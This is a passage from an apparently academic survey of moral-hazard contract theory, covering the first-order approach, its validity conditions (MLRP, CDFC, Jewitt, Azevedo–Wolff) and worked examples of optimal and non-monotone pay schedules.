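Poblete and Spulber also write the ratio as the hazard rate of luck (the chance of a particular level, given that luck is at least that good) multiplied by the rate at which effort can substitute for luck. If output is effort times an exponentially distributed amount of luck, the hazard rate is constant and the rate of substitution rises with luck, so the best contract is debt. A capped bonus suits work in which effort matters mainly when luck is bad.

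Oyer (2000) still requires that pay not fall as output rises, but doesn't limit how fast it can rise. In Georgiadis and Szentes's summary of the result, if the agent is risk-neutral and the score first rises and then falls with output, the best contract is a minimum wage plus a fixed bonus for output above a threshold. They place the threshold at the output with the highest score, which seems too high. The principal should instead choose the threshold that maximizes the average score above it, which is below the peak. For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the score peaks when output is 1.73 above a*, but the best threshold is only about 1.14 above a*.

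With a risk-averse agent, the principal can still use the wage formula if she first averages the score over any range of outputs where pay would otherwise fall. In the earlier example where C brought more output than D, the cheapest contract with nondecreasing pay gave the agent 16 after either one. Their probability-weighted average score is 3/7, and applying the formula to scores of −1 and 3/7 gives that contract's payments.

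### Two pay levels when data are plentiful

For a risk-averse agent, a contract with only two pay levels usually costs more than the cheapest possible contract. Frick, Iijima and Ishii studied how this disadvantage changes as the principal gets more data. In their model, a strictly risk-averse agent chooses once from a finite set of actions, and the principal then sees n independent readings. There is a minimum level of pay, low enough that the principal could leave an agent who shirks no better off than if he had refused the job.

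As n grows, expected pay under the cheapest contract approaches what it would be if she could observe the action. The difference shrinks exponentially:

exp[−K·n + o(n)],

where o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. The rate K is the smallest value, among all actions a that cost the agent less than a*, of

KL(a, a*) = E[log(f(x|a)/f(x|a*)) | a].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily one can tell from data generated under action a that the agent did not choose a*. The best contract with two pay levels achieves the same rate K. Under linear pay, the difference is at least of order 1/n, so for large enough n it is greater than under the two-level contract.

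In the four-outcome example with outside utility 2, K is about 0.196, so when there are already many readings, each additional one reduces the extra cost by about 18 percent.

A two-level contract can have an advantage over linear pay with moderate amounts of data. Frick, Iijima and Ishii work out an example with normally distributed readings that have variance 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works and 0 if he shirks. The principal would pay 16.1 if effort were observable. With 10 readings, linear pay costs 1.30 more than this, and the best two-level contract costs at most 0.58 more. With 20 readings, linear pay costs 0.65 more, and the best two-level contract costs less than 0.004 more.

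The best cutoff is lenient. Because the agent is risk-averse, the extra cost depends mainly on the variance of his utility when he works, which depends on how often a worker fails the test. With 20 readings and a cutoff halfway between the two means, a worker fails about 1 time in 80, and a shirker passes equally often. With a cutoff of 0.1, a shirker passes about a third of the time, but a worker fails only about 3 times in 100,000. To deter shirking, the principal then has to raise the difference in utility between passing and failing from 0.82 to 1.19. Even so, the variance of a worker's utility is about 200 times smaller than with the halfway cutoff. As n grows, the best cutoff moves toward a shirker's average result.

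The wage formula leads to the same conclusion. When the agent works and the principal has many readings, f(x|shirk)/f(x|work) is nearly always close to zero, so r is close to 1 and pay is almost constant. Under the cheapest contract, pay differs noticeably from this constant only for data that an agent who works hardly ever produces.

Leniency is less attractive when the floor is high enough to make shirking on the job better than leaving. If a shirker can pass the test, the principal must then give the worker a larger gain as well. Frick, Iijima and Ishii show that two pay levels still achieve the best rate when the agent can only work or shirk, but that this rate is lower. The cutoff should make the two kinds of error shrink equally fast. With outside utility and the floor both at zero, the four-outcome example is a borderline case of this. Its rate is about 0.049, so each further reading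 removes only about 5 percent of the extra cost.

These results require a gap between a* and the next action that takes less effort. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the ranking reverses when effort varies continuously. They study a company that pays people to judge which of two chatbot answers is better and inspects n of each person's judgments. The more care a person takes, the more likely each judgment is to pass inspection. The company's loss, relative to when it can observe effort, is of order 1/√(I·n·log n) under two-level pay and 1/(I·n) under linear pay, where I is the variance of the score from one inspection. No contract can improve on the order 1/n.

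A person who faces a cutoff takes slightly less care, stopping at the point where a little more would raise the chance of the bonus by just enough to justify the effort. This leaves the average result only about √(log n/n) above the cutoff, so the chance of failing shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n·log n). Under linear pay, the reward for extra care does not depend on how close the person is to a cutoff, and the remaining risk comes from the variance of the average result, which is of order 1/n. With n = 1,000 inspections, and ignoring constants, the loss is about 0.012 with a cutoff and 0.001 with linear pay.

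## Checking that larger deviations do not pay

The solution of the relaxed problem makes the agent's expected utility flat at the intended action a*, so a tiny change in effort neither helps nor hurts him. But expected utility can also be flat at a minimum, or at a local maximum that is lower than another. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that an employee who could work one minute less could also stay away from the office altogether. The score at a* describes how the data respond to working one minute less, and may badly misrepresent how they respond to staying away.

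### An option-like schedule with two peaks

Suppose output is normally distributed with mean a and variance 1, effort costs a²/2, the agent's utility from pay is √w, and pay cannot be negative. The principal wants effort of 3, so the score is x − 3. The wage formula then gives the agent no utility from pay up to some output K and a straight line above it:

v(x) = β·max(x − K, 0).

A little more effort raises this utility only if output exceeds K. The marginal benefit of effort is therefore β·Φ(a − K), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The marginal cost is a.

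If the agent's outside utility is 0, the relaxed problem gives K ≈ 1.69 and β ≈ 3.31. At effort 3, output exceeds K about 91 percent of the time, and the marginal benefit of effort equals its marginal cost, which is also 3. At low effort, output seldom reaches K, so a little more effort seldom raises the agent's pay. As effort rises from zero, the agent's expected utility rises to a peak at 0.25, falls until effort reaches 1.78, and then rises to a second peak at 3.

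The table gives his expected utility under the relaxed solutions for three levels of outside utility.

| Effort | Outside utility 0 | Outside utility 0.2 | Outside utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −0.32 | −0.15 | 0.58 |

In the first column, the agent prefers effort of 0.25 to the intended effort of 3, so the contract fails. In the second, his utility still has two peaks, but the one at 3 is higher. In the third, only the peak at 3 remains. Effort of 3 becomes the agent's best choice once his outside utility exceeds about 0.09. A sure wage of 0.008 would give him that much utility, whereas his expected pay under the contract is about 30.

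The local approximation is badly wrong at low effort. Using the score to extrapolate from effort 3, the principal would predict that an agent with outside utility 0 who cuts his effort to 0.25 gets an expected utility from pay of −3.75. The true value is 0.11, and a negative value is impossible because pay is never negative.

If the agent's outside utility is so low that the participation constraint does not bind, K rises to 3 and β to 6. The agent's first-order condition still holds at the intended effort of 3, but the marginal benefit rises faster than the marginal cost there, so this effort is a local minimum of the agent's expected utility.

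More randomness in output can remove the agent's gain from larger deviations. Let σ be the standard deviation of output. K never exceeds a* in the relaxed solution, so output exceeds K at least half the time under the intended effort, and β is therefore at most 2a*. If a* is below about 1.25σ, the marginal benefit never rises faster than the marginal cost, and the agent's expected utility has a single peak at a*, whatever his outside utility.

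### The direct check

For a given contract, the principal can compute

U(a) = E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a)

at every available action and look for a value above U(a*). With a few actions, this takes a few sums. In the earlier example with a third action, cutting corners, the same calculation exposed the failure of the averaged contract.

With continuous effort, she can compute U on a grid and bound how far the grid's maximum falls below the true maximum. In the first column of the table, the marginal benefit is at most β, so U falls at every effort above 3.31. Below that level, the slope of U lies between −3.31 and 3.31. The highest utility on a grid with points 0.01 apart is therefore within 0.017 of the true maximum, which is accurate enough to detect the agent's gain of 0.08.

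The check requires more information than the relaxed problem does. The principal needs to know the distribution of the data and the cost of effort at actions far from a*, including actions she may never have seen anyone take. She can estimate the score from an experiment with two similar contracts, but that experiment need not reveal the distribution or the cost at those distant actions.

Economists have looked for conditions that make the check unnecessary, partly because they often want to describe optimal contracts without specifying every number. Most of these conditions make U concave, and a concave function that is flat at a* has its maximum there.

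### When effort has diminishing returns at every output level

Rogerson combines MLRP with the convexity of the distribution function condition (CDFC). Let F(x|a) be the probability that output is at most x. CDFC requires F to be convex in the action at every x, that is, F_aa(x|a) ≥ 0.

The proof uses integration by parts. Let v(x) be the agent's utility from pay and x̄ the highest possible output. If v is differentiable, then

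E[v(x) | a] = v(x̄) − ∫ v′(x)·F(x|a) dx.

Differentiating twice with respect to the action and subtracting the cost of effort gives

U″(a) = −∫ v′(x)·F_aa(x|a) dx − c″(a).

MLRP makes the score nondecreasing in output, and pay in the relaxed solution never falls as the score rises, so v′ ≥ 0. With CDFC and a convex cost of effort, neither term in the second derivative of the agent's expected utility can be positive. Expected utility is therefore concave in effort, so the agent cannot gain by deviating from the effort level that satisfies the first-order condition.

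CDFC is easier to interpret if we treat a nondecreasing pay schedule as a stack of small raises, each of which the agent earns if output exceeds some level x. The chance of earning a given raise is 1 − F(x|a). Under CDFC, this chance grows more and more slowly as effort rises. Since this is true for every raise, the agent's total expected utility from pay also grows more and more slowly. The argument holds for any nondecreasing schedule, including one with a floor on pay.

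The four-outcome example meets the condition if the agent can work with any probability a and shirk otherwise. F and expected utility from pay are then both linear in a. If the cost of effort is convex, he cannot gain by deviating from any a at which the first-order condition holds.

Few familiar distributions satisfy CDFC, an objection Jewitt (1988) raised in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*. If output is effort plus luck, F_aa is the slope of the density of luck, so CDFC requires that density to rise all the way up to the best possible luck. A normal distribution violates this condition because its density falls above the mean.

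For years economists knew only one nontrivial distribution with both of Rogerson's properties, F(x|a) = xᵃ for output between 0 and 1. LiCalzi and Spaeter (2003), in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, found two large families of others. One member is

F(x|a) = x + (x − x²)/(a + 1).

Here the second derivative with respect to a is 2(x − x²)/(a + 1)³, which is never negative. The density falls steadily as output rises, but other members of the family have a single-humped density, so CDFC does not require an oddly shaped distribution of luck. LiCalzi and Spaeter conclude that MLRP and CDFC are hard to satisfy together but are compatible with plausible densities.

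A more basic limitation is that CDFC must fail when output becomes a very accurate measure of effort (Conlon 2009, *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multisignal Principal-Agent Problems*). When luck has little effect on output, the chance that output exceeds a given level is close to zero until effort approaches that level, then jumps almost to one, so returns to effort increase before they diminish.

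### When utility is concave in output

Jewitt's approach relaxes the condition on the distribution but restricts how the agent's utility from pay can vary with output. Conlon's *Supplement* (2009) states the conditions and gives Jewitt's original proof, which Jewitt had not published.

The first condition is that the score is nondecreasing and concave in output. The second concerns the agent's utility at the payment given by the wage formula,

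ω(z) = u(L(z)),

which must be concave in z. Together these make v(x) = ω(λ + μ·s(x)) a nondecreasing, concave function of output. With constant relative risk aversion γ, ω is concave if γ is at least 1/2. It is also concave for log utility and for constant absolute risk aversion.

The third condition concerns the average shortfall of output below any level b,

E[max(b − x, 0) | a] = ∫_{−∞}^{b} F(x|a) dx.

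The shortfall must be nonincreasing and convex in effort. This condition is weaker than CDFC, because F can be concave in effort at some outputs as long as the integral is convex. If output is effort plus luck, the condition holds for any distribution of luck, because the shortfall is convex in effort for each amount of luck and averaging over luck preserves convexity.

The last step of the proof approximates v by a constant minus a positive combination of such shortfalls for different values of b, which is possible for any nondecreasing concave function of output. The expected value of each shortfall is convex in effort, so expected utility is concave in effort. Stole lists several cases that the result covers when the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, including Poisson output with mean a.

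This proof fails when a floor on pay binds. The option-like example meets all three conditions, since the score and ω are linear and the shortfall condition holds. But the floor makes utility convex in output, because utility is flat up to K and rises beyond it. Removing the floor may not help. Azevedo and Wolff note that normal output and log utility meet Jewitt's conditions on shape, but that without a floor the relaxed problem has no solution to which his theorem could apply.

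### Comparing two gambles

Rogerson's and Jewitt's proofs look different, but Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, derives both from one comparison. Replace the density f(x|a) with its tangent line at the intended action:

f^L(x|a) = f(x|a*)·[1 + s(x)(a − a*)].

This is the approximation used earlier to explain what the score captures. Suppose it is exact at every action for an imaginary agent whose cost of effort is the tangent line to c at a*. If the contract meets the local incentive constraint, this agent gets utility U(a*) from every action.

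The intended action is therefore best for the real agent if, at every action, he does no better than the imaginary one. Because c is convex, the real agent's costs are at least as high. It is then enough that the imaginary agent's expected utility from pay is at least as high:

∫ v(x)·f^L(x|a) dx ≥ ∫ v(x)·f(x|a) dx.

Checking for larger deviations thus means comparing two gambles at the same action. The function f^L may be negative for some x, so it is not always a true density. Kirkegaard shows that adding a constant to both sides and rescaling turns them into true densities without changing the comparison.

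One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if its distribution function is nowhere higher, and everyone who prefers more to less then prefers it. If F is convex in effort, its tangent line is nowhere above it, so the imaginary gamble it describes is better under any nondecreasing contract, which is Rogerson's result. Second-order dominance compares the integrals of the distribution functions and ranks gambles for people who are also risk-averse. Applying it to the tangent line gives Jewitt's result.

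In the option-like example, the inequality fails at every outside utility. Since v is convex in output and output is effort plus luck, the agent's expected utility from pay is convex in effort and lies above its tangent line. Any deviation therefore gives him more expected utility from pay than the tangent line implies. When he still chooses effort of 3, it is because the rising marginal cost of effort, which the inequality leaves out, outweighs this extra utility.

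### Several measurements

Jewitt's proof is hard to extend to a principal who has several measurements. The natural counterpart of a shortfall is a shortfall in a weighted sum of the measurements, but Conlon's supplement proves that combinations of such shortfalls cannot reproduce even a simple concave function like the smaller of two measurements. The supplement also constructs a distribution in which the score rises with both measurements and every weighted shortfall meets the required condition, yet the expected value of a nondecreasing concave function is not concave in effort.

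Conlon therefore makes the stronger assumption that each measurement is a function of effort and luck, and is concave in effort when luck is held fixed. If the agent's utility from pay is nondecreasing and jointly concave in the measurements, then it is concave in effort for any fixed luck, and its average over luck is also concave in effort.

Conlon's other result generalizes Rogerson's. A set of possible data is increasing if data in the set stay in it when any measurement rises. The concave increasing-set probability condition (CISP) requires the probability that the data fall in any such set to be concave in effort. If pay never falls when a measurement rises, the agent earns each small raise when the data fall in some increasing set, so the earlier argument about the stack applies.

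This condition fails if the principal has enough independent readings from the same distribution, because together they become very accurate. Kirkegaard instead requires only that the joint distribution function F(x|a), the probability that every measurement is at or below a given level, be convex in effort. For independent measurements, F is the product of the separate distribution functions, so it is decreasing and convex in effort if each of them is. The approach therefore remains valid however many independent measurements the principal adds, provided each satisfies MLRP and CDFC.

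In exchange, Kirkegaard needs further conditions on ω. With two measurements, a good result on one must add less to the agent's utility when the other is also good. With n independent measurements, the first n derivatives of ω must alternate in sign, starting with a positive one. Log utility, constant absolute risk aversion and constant relative risk aversion of at least 1/2 all meet this requirement. Kirkegaard also assumes that pay never reaches a floor.

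Jung and Kim instead start from the fact that a risk-neutral principal bases pay only on the score. Let G(q|a) be the probability that the score, computed at a*, is at most q when the agent takes action a. If G is convex in a for every q, Rogerson's proof works with the score in place of output:

E[v(s) | a] = v(q̄) − ∫ v′(q)·G(q|a) dq,

where q̄ is the highest possible score. However many measurements there are, the principal has to examine only one distribution. She also doesn't need MLRP, because pay in the relaxed solution rises with the score whether or not it rises with output. For instance, when outcome C brought more output than D, the score fell between the two highest output levels. If the agent can work with any probability a, G is still linear in a, and the first-order approach is valid.

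Jung and Kim also extend Jewitt's approach by requiring utility to be concave in the score, but a binding floor again rules out this concavity. G can also pose the same problem as F. For example, a score based on any number of jointly normal measurements, with means linear in effort and fixed variances, is itself normal, so G is not convex in effort.

All these conditions are meant to ensure that the agent's expected utility is concave, which is more than the principal needs. In the middle column of the table, expected utility has two peaks and the intended action is still best. Jung, Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models*, look for a second contract, the proxy, under which a* is known to be the agent's best choice. If the relaxed solution gives him the same expected utility as the proxy at a* and less than the proxy at every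 other action, a* is also best under the relaxed solution. They give four sets of conditions under which such a proxy exists, one of them for contracts with a binding floor. Their condition on the density covers the normal distribution.

### High outside utility

In the option-like example, raising the agent's outside utility repaired the contract. Azevedo and Wolff prove that this happens under broad conditions. They fix the intended action, set a minimum level of pay and assume that the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. They then show that the first-order approach is valid at every feasible outside utility above some level.

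One of the two main assumptions is that the agent is sufficiently risk-averse. Constant absolute risk aversion and constant relative risk aversion above 1 both satisfy this if the agent's initial wealth is low enough. Log utility requires a separate condition. An extension covers relative risk aversion between 0 and 1 for normal, Poisson, exponential and several other common distributions.

The other assumption concerns data with low scores. There must be a large enough range of them in which

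f_aa(x|a) ≥ 0 for every action a.

Data for which f_aa, the second derivative of the density with respect to effort, is positive may become rarer as effort rises, but at a diminishing rate. If output is normal with mean equal to effort, f_aa is positive whenever output is more than one standard deviation from its mean. It is therefore positive at every effort level for outputs more than one standard deviation below the lowest possible effort.

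To follow the proof, let v₀ be the agent's utility from pay at a score of zero. Since total probability is always 1, f_aa integrates to zero, and subtracting v₀ from v changes nothing:

U″(a) = ∫ [v(x) − v₀]·f_aa(x|a) dx − c″(a).

As the agent's outside utility rises, so does v₀. Suppose he still got only the floor at every score up to some negative cutoff q. The gap between v₀ and the utility of the floor would then provide an incentive of at least

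[v₀ − u(w_min)]·E[max(−s, 0) for scores up to q],

where scores above q contribute nothing to the average. If the gap can grow large enough, this eventually exceeds c′(a*), which is all the incentive the contract may provide. The score at which pay leaves the floor must therefore move below q. In the option-like example, the corresponding output K drops from 1.69 to 1.26 as outside utility rises from 0 to 1.

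At low scores, v is below v₀ and f_aa is not negative, so these data cannot make expected utility less concave. The remaining data could. But if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse and rich enough, a given rise in the score adds so little utility that c″ outweighs their effect, and U is concave at every action.

Azevedo and Wolff illustrate the result with an agent who has log utility and $50,000 of his own. Output is normal with a standard deviation of $50,000, the cost of effort is quadratic, and the principal chooses both the contract and the intended action. They express outside utility as a reservation wage, the sure payment that would give the agent the same utility. The first-order approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000 and holds at every positive one they show, up to $50,000.

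The failure at −$1,000 occurs because the relaxed problem ignores the agent's option to make no effort. Pay can't be negative, so an agent who makes no effort keeps at least his $50,000, and no contract can hold him to the utility of $49,000. The option-like example shows that even a reservation wage of exactly zero may not be enough, although a tiny increase was enough in that example.

### How often the first-order approach fails

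The theorem does not specify how high the agent's outside utility must be. Azevedo and Wolff therefore solved 25 numerical specifications, with eight families of output distribution and various levels of noise, wealth and effort cost. Relative risk aversion ranged from 0.25 to 2. Except in the cases with Student's t distribution, the approach held at every reservation wage above some threshold. That threshold was at most slightly higher than the "monopsony wage", the wage equivalent to what the agent would get if the principal could ignore the participation constraint. Some of these specifications did not meet the theorem's numerical requirements, so the approach works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

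Azevedo and Wolff included Student's t as a deliberately hard case, and the approach often failed there. The score is lowest when output is σ√d below a*, and it rises back toward zero as output falls further. Every range of low scores therefore includes the score at that output. If the agent can choose an effort equal to that output, the density peaks there and f_aa is negative, so no range of low scores satisfies the theorem's second assumption.

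The experiments suggest that, when luck has thin tails, failures are uncommon at the outside utilities that matter in practice. This seems to contradict the older view. Azevedo and Wolff quote Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, who call the conditions for the approach "typically quite demanding", and Conlon expected the approach itself to fail in many cases with option-like pay. But the earlier theorems seek a guarantee for every outside utility, and the normal example with log utility shows that any such guarantee must exclude some ordinary cases. The older work does not establish that failures are common at the outside utilities that matter in practice. A researcher who knows nothing about the agent's alternatives still needs the earlier theorems' stronger conditions.

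The evidence is limited to a small, chosen set of specifications, each with quadratic effort costs. When the principal also chooses the action, a high outside utility tends to push her choice toward the lowest effort, which can make the approach valid for a trivial reason. Azevedo and Wolff state their theorem for a fixed action to exclude this case.

Outside the Student's t cases, the failures they found occur at reservation wages below or only slightly above the monopsony wage. Below the monopsony wage, the agent gets more than he needs to accept the job. This is true of the managers and retail staff in the earlier examples who would stay even for less pay, so a firm that designs an option-like contract for them has the most reason to compute their utility from doing very little.

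## What to do when larger deviations bind

When the check finds an action a₁ that the agent prefers to a*, the principal can add a constraint against that action and solve for the cheapest contract again. Define

r₁(x) = 1 − f(x|a₁)/f(x|a*).

This is the two-action score with a₁ in place of shirking. Choosing a* instead of a₁ must raise the agent's utility from pay by at least the extra cost of effort, so the new constraint is

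E[v(x)·r₁(x) | a*] ≥ c(a*) − c(a₁).

The constraint is linear in v, the utility from pay, so the problem is still a convex program of the kind Grossman and Hart described. Suppose the contract has to deter several deviations, a₁, a₂ and so on. With a price δᵢ ≥ 0 on each constraint, pointwise minimization gives

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + Σᵢ δᵢ·[1 − f(x|aᵢ)/f(x|a*)]

wherever pay is above the floor. If the agent strictly prefers a* to some deviation, the price on that constraint is zero and its term drops out. When effort is continuous and a* lies inside its range, the local constraint adds the familiar term μ·s(x). This is a limiting case of the other terms, because rᵢ(x) is approximately (a* − aᵢ)·s(x) for a deviation slightly below a*.

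The condition fixes the four-outcome contract that failed when the agent could cut corners. That contract paid the same after A and B, although B, unlike A, is evidence of cutting corners.

| Outcome | r against shirking | r against cutting corners | Old pay | New pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.17 | 14.21 | 14.04 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.375 | 17.25 | 17.38 |

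In the new contract, λ is 6, the weight on the shirking term is 4.08, and the weight on the cutting-corners term is 0.79. The agent is now indifferent among all three actions. Expected pay rises only from 11.308 to 11.318.

### One index whose weights depend on the whole problem

Pay is still a nondecreasing function of a single number, the weighted sum of the terms rᵢ(x). If D is the total of the weights, this sum equals

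D·[1 − f̄(x)/f(x|a*)], where f̄(x) = Σᵢ (δᵢ/D)·f(x|aᵢ).

The density f̄ describes the data from an agent who picks one of the deviations at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The principal therefore pays as if this random choice were the only alternative to a*. In the repaired contract, the random choice puts probability 0.84 on shirking and 0.16 on cutting corners.

The ordinary score depends only on the distribution of the data, but the weights in the new index also depend on the agent's costs and possibly on his utility function, his outside utility and the floor on pay. Before she knows the weights, the principal can still reduce the data to the list of ratios r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on. This list is a sufficient statistic for distinguishing among a* and the deviations, so averaging utility over data with the same list preserves all those incentive constraints. But she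 must solve the contract problem to reduce the list to one number.

### Actions with several dimensions

An agent may choose several things at once, such as how long to work and how carefully. Ke (2012), in *A Max-min-max Approach for General Moral Hazard Problem*, gives the action a separate score for each dimension, s_j(x), the derivative of log f(x|a) with respect to a_j at a*. With one distant deviation â, the pay condition becomes

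1/u′(w(x)) = λ + Σ_j μ_j·s_j(x) + δ·[1 − f(x|â)/f(x|a*)].

Each dimension has its own local constraint, E[v(x)·s_j(x) | a*] = ∂c/∂a_j, and its own multiplier. Further distant deviations each add another term.

The earlier argument that μ is positive no longer applies to each multiplier separately. If no distant deviation binds, pay rises with Σ_j μ_j·s_j(x), so their covariance is positive whenever pay varies. This covariance equals Σ_j μ_j·∂c/∂a_j by the local constraints, so that sum must be positive, but some of the multipliers may be negative.

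The bank employee who can open fake accounts has a negative multiplier. Let a be the effort spent finding customers and b the effort spent on fakes, with marginal costs of 1 and 0.4. The account count x has mean a + b, deposits y have mean a, and the noise in each is independent and normal with variance 1. The scores at the intended action, with no fakes, are

s_a = (x − a*) + (y − a*) and s_b = x − a*.

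Because b cannot go below zero, its local constraint is an inequality: E[v·s_b] may be at most 0.4. With u = √w and a floor low enough to ignore, the cheapest contract gives the agent utility from pay equal to a constant plus

0.6·s_a − 0.2·s_b = 0.4(x − a*) + 0.6(y − a*).

If fakes were impossible, both coefficients would be 0.5. The negative weight on s_b lowers the account count's coefficient to 0.4, the limit found earlier.

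### When the best outcome must earn less

Pay may not rise with the outcome, even when effort has a single dimension and MLRP holds. The following example has three actions and three outcomes.

| Action | Cost of effort | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Intended | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

MLRP holds because moving from low to intended effort multiplies the three probabilities by 0.67, 1.11 and 1.67, and moving from intended to high effort multiplies them by 0.72, 0.78 and 1.5. Let u = √w and let the agent's outside utility be 4.

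Suppose the principal first considers only a deviation to the low action. The cheapest contract that deters it gives the agent utilities from pay of 1.43, 5.71 and 7.86, at an expected cost of 32.14. But under this contract, high effort would give him 4.26 after subtracting the disutility of effort, compared with 4 from the intended action, so he would work harder than the principal intends.

With a constraint against each deviation, the utilities from pay are 0.870, 7.391 and 6.739. The corresponding payments are 0.76, 54.63 and 45.42, so the best outcome earns less than the middle one. The agent's utility from each action is

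- low: 0.5(0.870) + 0.3(7.391) + 0.2(6.739) = 4.00
- intended: (0.870 + 7.391 + 6.739)/3 − 1 = 4.00
- high: 0.24(0.870) + 0.26(7.391) + 0.5(6.739) − 1.5 = 4.00

Both incentive constraints and the participation constraint therefore bind. The pay condition holds with λ = 10 and weights of 22.87 on the low action and 11.34 on the high one. For the middle outcome, it gives 10 + 22.87(0.1) + 11.34(0.22) = 14.78, which is twice 7.391. Since the problem is a convex program and neither weight is negative, this is the cheapest contract, at a cost of 33.60.

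The random deviation for these weights is low effort with probability 0.67 and high effort with probability 0.33. It produces the three outcomes with probabilities 0.414, 0.287 and 0.299, while the intended action produces each with probability 1/3. The middle outcome is least likely under the deviation, so it is the strongest evidence of the intended action and the contract pays the most for it.

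In fact, no contract in which pay never falls as the outcome improves can implement the intended action. Let d₁ be the extra utility from pay for the middle outcome over the worst, and d₂ the extra for the best over the middle. Under a nondecreasing contract, neither is negative. Moving from low to intended effort raises the chance of at least the middle outcome by 1/6 and the chance of the best by 2/15. To deter low effort, the contract must satisfy

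d₁/6 + 2d₂/15 ≥ 1.

Moving from intended to high effort raises those chances by 7/75 and 1/6. Since 7/75 is 0.56 times 1/6, and 1/6 is more than 0.56 times 2/15,

7d₁/75 + d₂/6 ≥ 0.56·(d₁/6 + 2d₂/15) ≥ 0.56.

High effort costs the agent only 0.5 more than the intended effort, so the agent would choose high effort instead. The proof uses only the probabilities and the costs of effort, so changing the agent's utility of money or outside utility would not help. If the agent can discard output, pay must in effect be nondecreasing, and the principal cannot get the intended action however much it pays.

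The result is sensitive to the cost of high effort. In the following table, the probabilities stay the same and only the extra cost of high effort over intended effort changes.

| Extra cost of high effort | Pay, worst outcome | Pay, middle outcome | Pay, best outcome | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 54.63 | 45.42 | 33.60 |
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 49.00 | 49.00 | 33.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.18 | 45.42 | 51.47 | 32.69 |
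| 0.76 or more | 2.04 | 32.65 | 61.73 | 32.14 |

A small change in the agent's costs reverses the ranking of the two better outcomes, even though the statistical evidence does not change. Once high effort costs about 0.76 more than intended effort, the agent no longer wants to choose it, and the principal can ignore that deviation.

### Grossman and Hart's example

Grossman and Hart discovered this kind of reversal in 1983. In their example, the probabilities of the three outcomes are (2/3, 1/4, 1/12) under the least costly action, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) under the middle action, and (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) under the most costly action. The agent's utility from pay w is the cube root of 3w. The cheapest contract for the middle action pays 0, 0.94 and 0.77 for the three outcomes, and it leaves the agent indifferent among all three actions.

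They also claimed that one could choose revenues for the three outcomes, rising from worst to best, so that the principal would want the middle action. Monahan and Vemuri (1987), in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*, disproved this by showing that, with three outcomes and MLRP, a risk-neutral principal whose revenue rises with the outcome never chooses an action that requires pay to fall as the outcome improves.

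The inequality in the proof above explains why this is so in the first example. The cheapest contracts for low, intended and high effort cost 16, 33.60 and 35.06. The principal would prefer intended to low effort only if it raised expected revenue by at least 17.60. If revenue rises with the outcome, going from intended to high effort would then raise expected revenue by at least 0.56 times that amount, or 9.86. Expected pay would rise by only 1.46, so she would do better to ask for high effort.

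Both counterexamples concern the cheapest contract for a given action. They do not show that a principal who also chooses the action would ever offer such a contract. Monahan and Vemuri suspected that their result holds for any finite number of outcomes, but they proved it only for three.

### Why higher actions cause the trouble

The rearrangement moves larger payments to higher scores. Under MLRP, higher scores correspond to better outcomes, so this strengthens the incentive to choose a* over any lower action. But it also makes every higher action more attractive.

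In the example, suppose the principal swaps the agent's utilities after the two better outcomes, so that he gets 7.39 after the best outcome and 6.74 after the middle one. The intended action still gives him 4 after the cost of effort. Low effort now gives him 3.93, so the contract deters it more strongly than before. But high effort gives him 4.16, so he chooses it.

Dean (2017) makes the same point with the pay condition in *G5212*, a set of game theory lectures. Under MLRP, the term 1 − f(x|aᵢ)/f(x|a*) rises with the outcome x if aᵢ is below a* and falls if aᵢ is above it. If only actions below a* have positive weights, every term on the right side of the condition rises with the outcome, and so does pay.

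Monotone contracts suffice when a* is the highest available action. Reordering the payments of any contract that implements a*, as in the earlier proof, changes neither expected pay nor the agent's expected utility from a*. For every lower action aᵢ, the incentive E[v(x)·rᵢ(x) | a*] rises or stays the same, because rᵢ never falls as the outcome improves. So all the incentive constraints still hold, including those against distant actions.

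When the agent can take actions higher than the one the principal wants, the principal can first ignore them and find the cheapest contract that deters the lower ones. Under MLRP, pay in this contract never falls as the outcome improves. If the agent does not prefer a higher action under this contract, the contract is also the cheapest overall. Rogerson's convexity condition guarantees this, but the last row of the table shows that the condition is not necessary. There, the contract deters high effort when the extra cost of high effort is 0.76, while Dean's version of the condition for finitely many actions requires at least 1.25.

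### A continuum of outcomes

Ke and Ryan argue that such reversals come from having only finitely many outcomes, which leave the principal too little flexibility. Besides MLRP, their theorem that pay never falls as output rises needs the following assumptions:

- Output and effort each vary over an interval. The density of output is continuous in output and twice continuously differentiable in effort, and the same outputs are possible at every effort.
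- The agent is strictly risk-averse, and the principal is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Either the agent's utility has no upper limit, or the principal's has no lower limit.
- The minimum wage alone would not persuade the agent to take the job, even at the least costly effort.
- An optimal contract for a* exists. Under it, the participation constraint binds and the agent is indifferent between a* and at least one other action.

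They derive the pay condition with a single distant deviation â. For a risk-neutral principal it is

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + δ·[1 − f(x|â)/f(x|a*)].

If â is below a* and δ is positive, pay rises with output under MLRP.

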